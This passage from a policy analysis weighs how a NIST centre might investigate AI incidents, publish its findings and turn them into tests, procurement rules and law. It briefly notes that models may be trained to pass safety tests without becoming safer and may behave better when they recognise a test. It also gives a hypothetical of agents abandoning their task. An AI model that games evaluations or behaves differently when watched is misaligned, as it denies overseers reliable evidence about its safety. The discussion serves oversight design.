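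Outside experts would bring current knowledge of how the newest models work. But many of them work, have worked, or hope to work for AI companies, and the evaluation groups depend on companies for access. A small permanent team could run each investigation and bring in outsiders under contracts signed beforehand. Signing early would help avoid the purchasing delays NIST had at Surfside.

Being able to publish evidence matters as much as having access to it. Both the Great American draft and the AI Security and Innovation Act would let the centre publish information from a company only with that company's consent. This rule may encourage companies to share information, and it is reasonable for routine testing. But after a serious failure, it would let the company under investigation decide how much of the evidence the public could see.

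Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly report would combine and anonymise information about incidents. This would protect trade secrets and could reveal trends, but another developer could not use the report to check whether its own agents had the same fault. BRE's unpublished cladding test shows the risk of only a few officials knowing about a finding.

Some details would have to stay secret, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard that many companies still use. A law could require the team to publish each incident's cause and the team's recommendations by a deadline, and to give written reasons for anything it withholds. An advisory committee with security clearances could read the full report. These rules would also have made it harder for the administration to stop the centre's reports in June without giving a reason.

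### From a finding to a rule

Hoefer argued that incident reports give evaluators real behaviour to test for and give standards bodies evidence about which precautions work. An investigation could give them more, because it would also test what caused the behaviour. Suppose a team found that agents often leave their task when a practice web page fails to load. The finding could travel like this:

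| Stage | What it would contain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Run an agent hundreds of times with the page broken and count how often it leaves its task | NIST |
| NIST guideline | Developers should run the test before release and block access to real websites during training | NIST, usually after public comment |
| International standard | The same procedure and definitions for every country | National standards bodies, voting through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
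| Procurement rule | Federal agencies buy only agents that pass | The White House and the agencies that buy them |
| Law | Every developer must run the test | Congress |

NIST can complete the first two stages itself. It published a report on its May workshop in less than six months, although a tested measurement method would need more work. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, but the government can adopt a procurement rule without waiting for one. In June 2015, for example, NIST published guidelines on how government contractors should protect sensitive information. The Defense Department made them a condition of its contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

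That took about two and a half years, compared with nearly ten for the tornado rules. Unlike most new building codes, AI rules could also cover systems already in use, because developers can update those systems. Only a few developers make the most advanced models, so a rule for federal purchases would reach most of them at once.

Moving quickly also has risks. For years, the Defense Department mostly relied on contractors to confirm that they were following the 2015 guidelines, and many were not. A test for AI agents can also go out of date quickly. Developers may train a model on situations so similar to the test that it passes without becoming safer elsewhere, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. NIST would have to keep changing the test, so a procurement rule should refer to the latest version instead of specifying the test's details.

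The confidentiality clauses could also make it harder to base rules on an investigation's findings. Both the Great American draft and the AI Security and Innovation Act would forbid any government to use what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. A voluntary guideline would probably be safe, but a company could challenge a binding rule based on its own incident. Congress could avoid this by exempting an investigation's published findings from the clauses.

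### The case for an independent board

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent body to investigate AI incidents. The White House's growing control over the AI centre makes lack of independence a serious objection to using NIST. Transformer also noted that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with finding that a leading American company was careless.

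Another conflict arises inside the centre because it tests models before release, so an investigator there might have to ask why colleagues had missed a fault. BRE had a similar problem when it both tested cladding and investigated fires. An independent board could also criticise how a company or agency was run, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with Microsoft, while NIST's building teams mostly keep to physical causes.

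But putting a board outside NIST would not by itself protect the board, as the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. NIST's building investigations have continued under four presidents, probably because a statute requires them to produce a published report and because they rarely threaten anyone in Washington. AI investigations could be given a similar statute, but they could not be made as unthreatening, since a finding against a major AI company would be far more political than one about a pool deck.

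A new board would also need years to hire engineers and build laboratories, and it would still have to persuade NIST to turn its findings into tests. One compromise would be to put the team in NIST but outside the AI centre, with its own budget line and a legal duty to publish. Because the same person currently runs both NIST and the centre, the law would have to let somebody else decide whether to open a case, or at least require written reasons for refusing one. Another compromise would be for an independent board to choose the cases and publish the reports while NIST did the technical work. That would protect investigations better from political pressure, but the two bodies could easily disagree over money, access and who made the final decision on the cause.

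Some members of Congress have discussed moving the whole centre to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with secret work, which would both help with replaying a dangerous model. But all three departments report to the President, so a move would do little to address the concern about political pressure.

### The risk to voluntary cooperation

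The other main objection is that NIST would lose companies' trust if it investigated incidents. Companies let the AI centre test unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. If the same officials could return with a subpoena after an accident, a company's lawyers might advise it to share less beforehand or not to sign an agreement. The government could then learn more about failures but less about the dangerous abilities of models that had not yet failed.

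NIST's experience with buildings is somewhat reassuring. It never used its subpoena power in the World Trade Center investigation, and engineers and manufacturers have kept working with it on standards since. But a building's owner may deal with NIST only once, whereas an AI company might share a new model with it every few months and so would have more chances to stop cooperating.

Separating the two jobs would reduce the risk. Testers could keep confidential what they learned under the voluntary agreements, and investigators would have to request it formally after an incident. The protections for interviews and reports would also give companies a new reason to cooperate. Some companies may welcome a credible outside explanation of an incident, especially if their customers no longer trust the company's own explanation. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the AI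 centre more money and support, though it is easier for a company to support a testing centre than one that can demand its records.

Voluntary cooperation also has limits even without investigations, since a company can decline a test, withhold a log or refuse to let the centre publish. If the fear of losing cooperation ruled out any power to compel evidence, NIST could investigate only the failures that companies agreed to have investigated.
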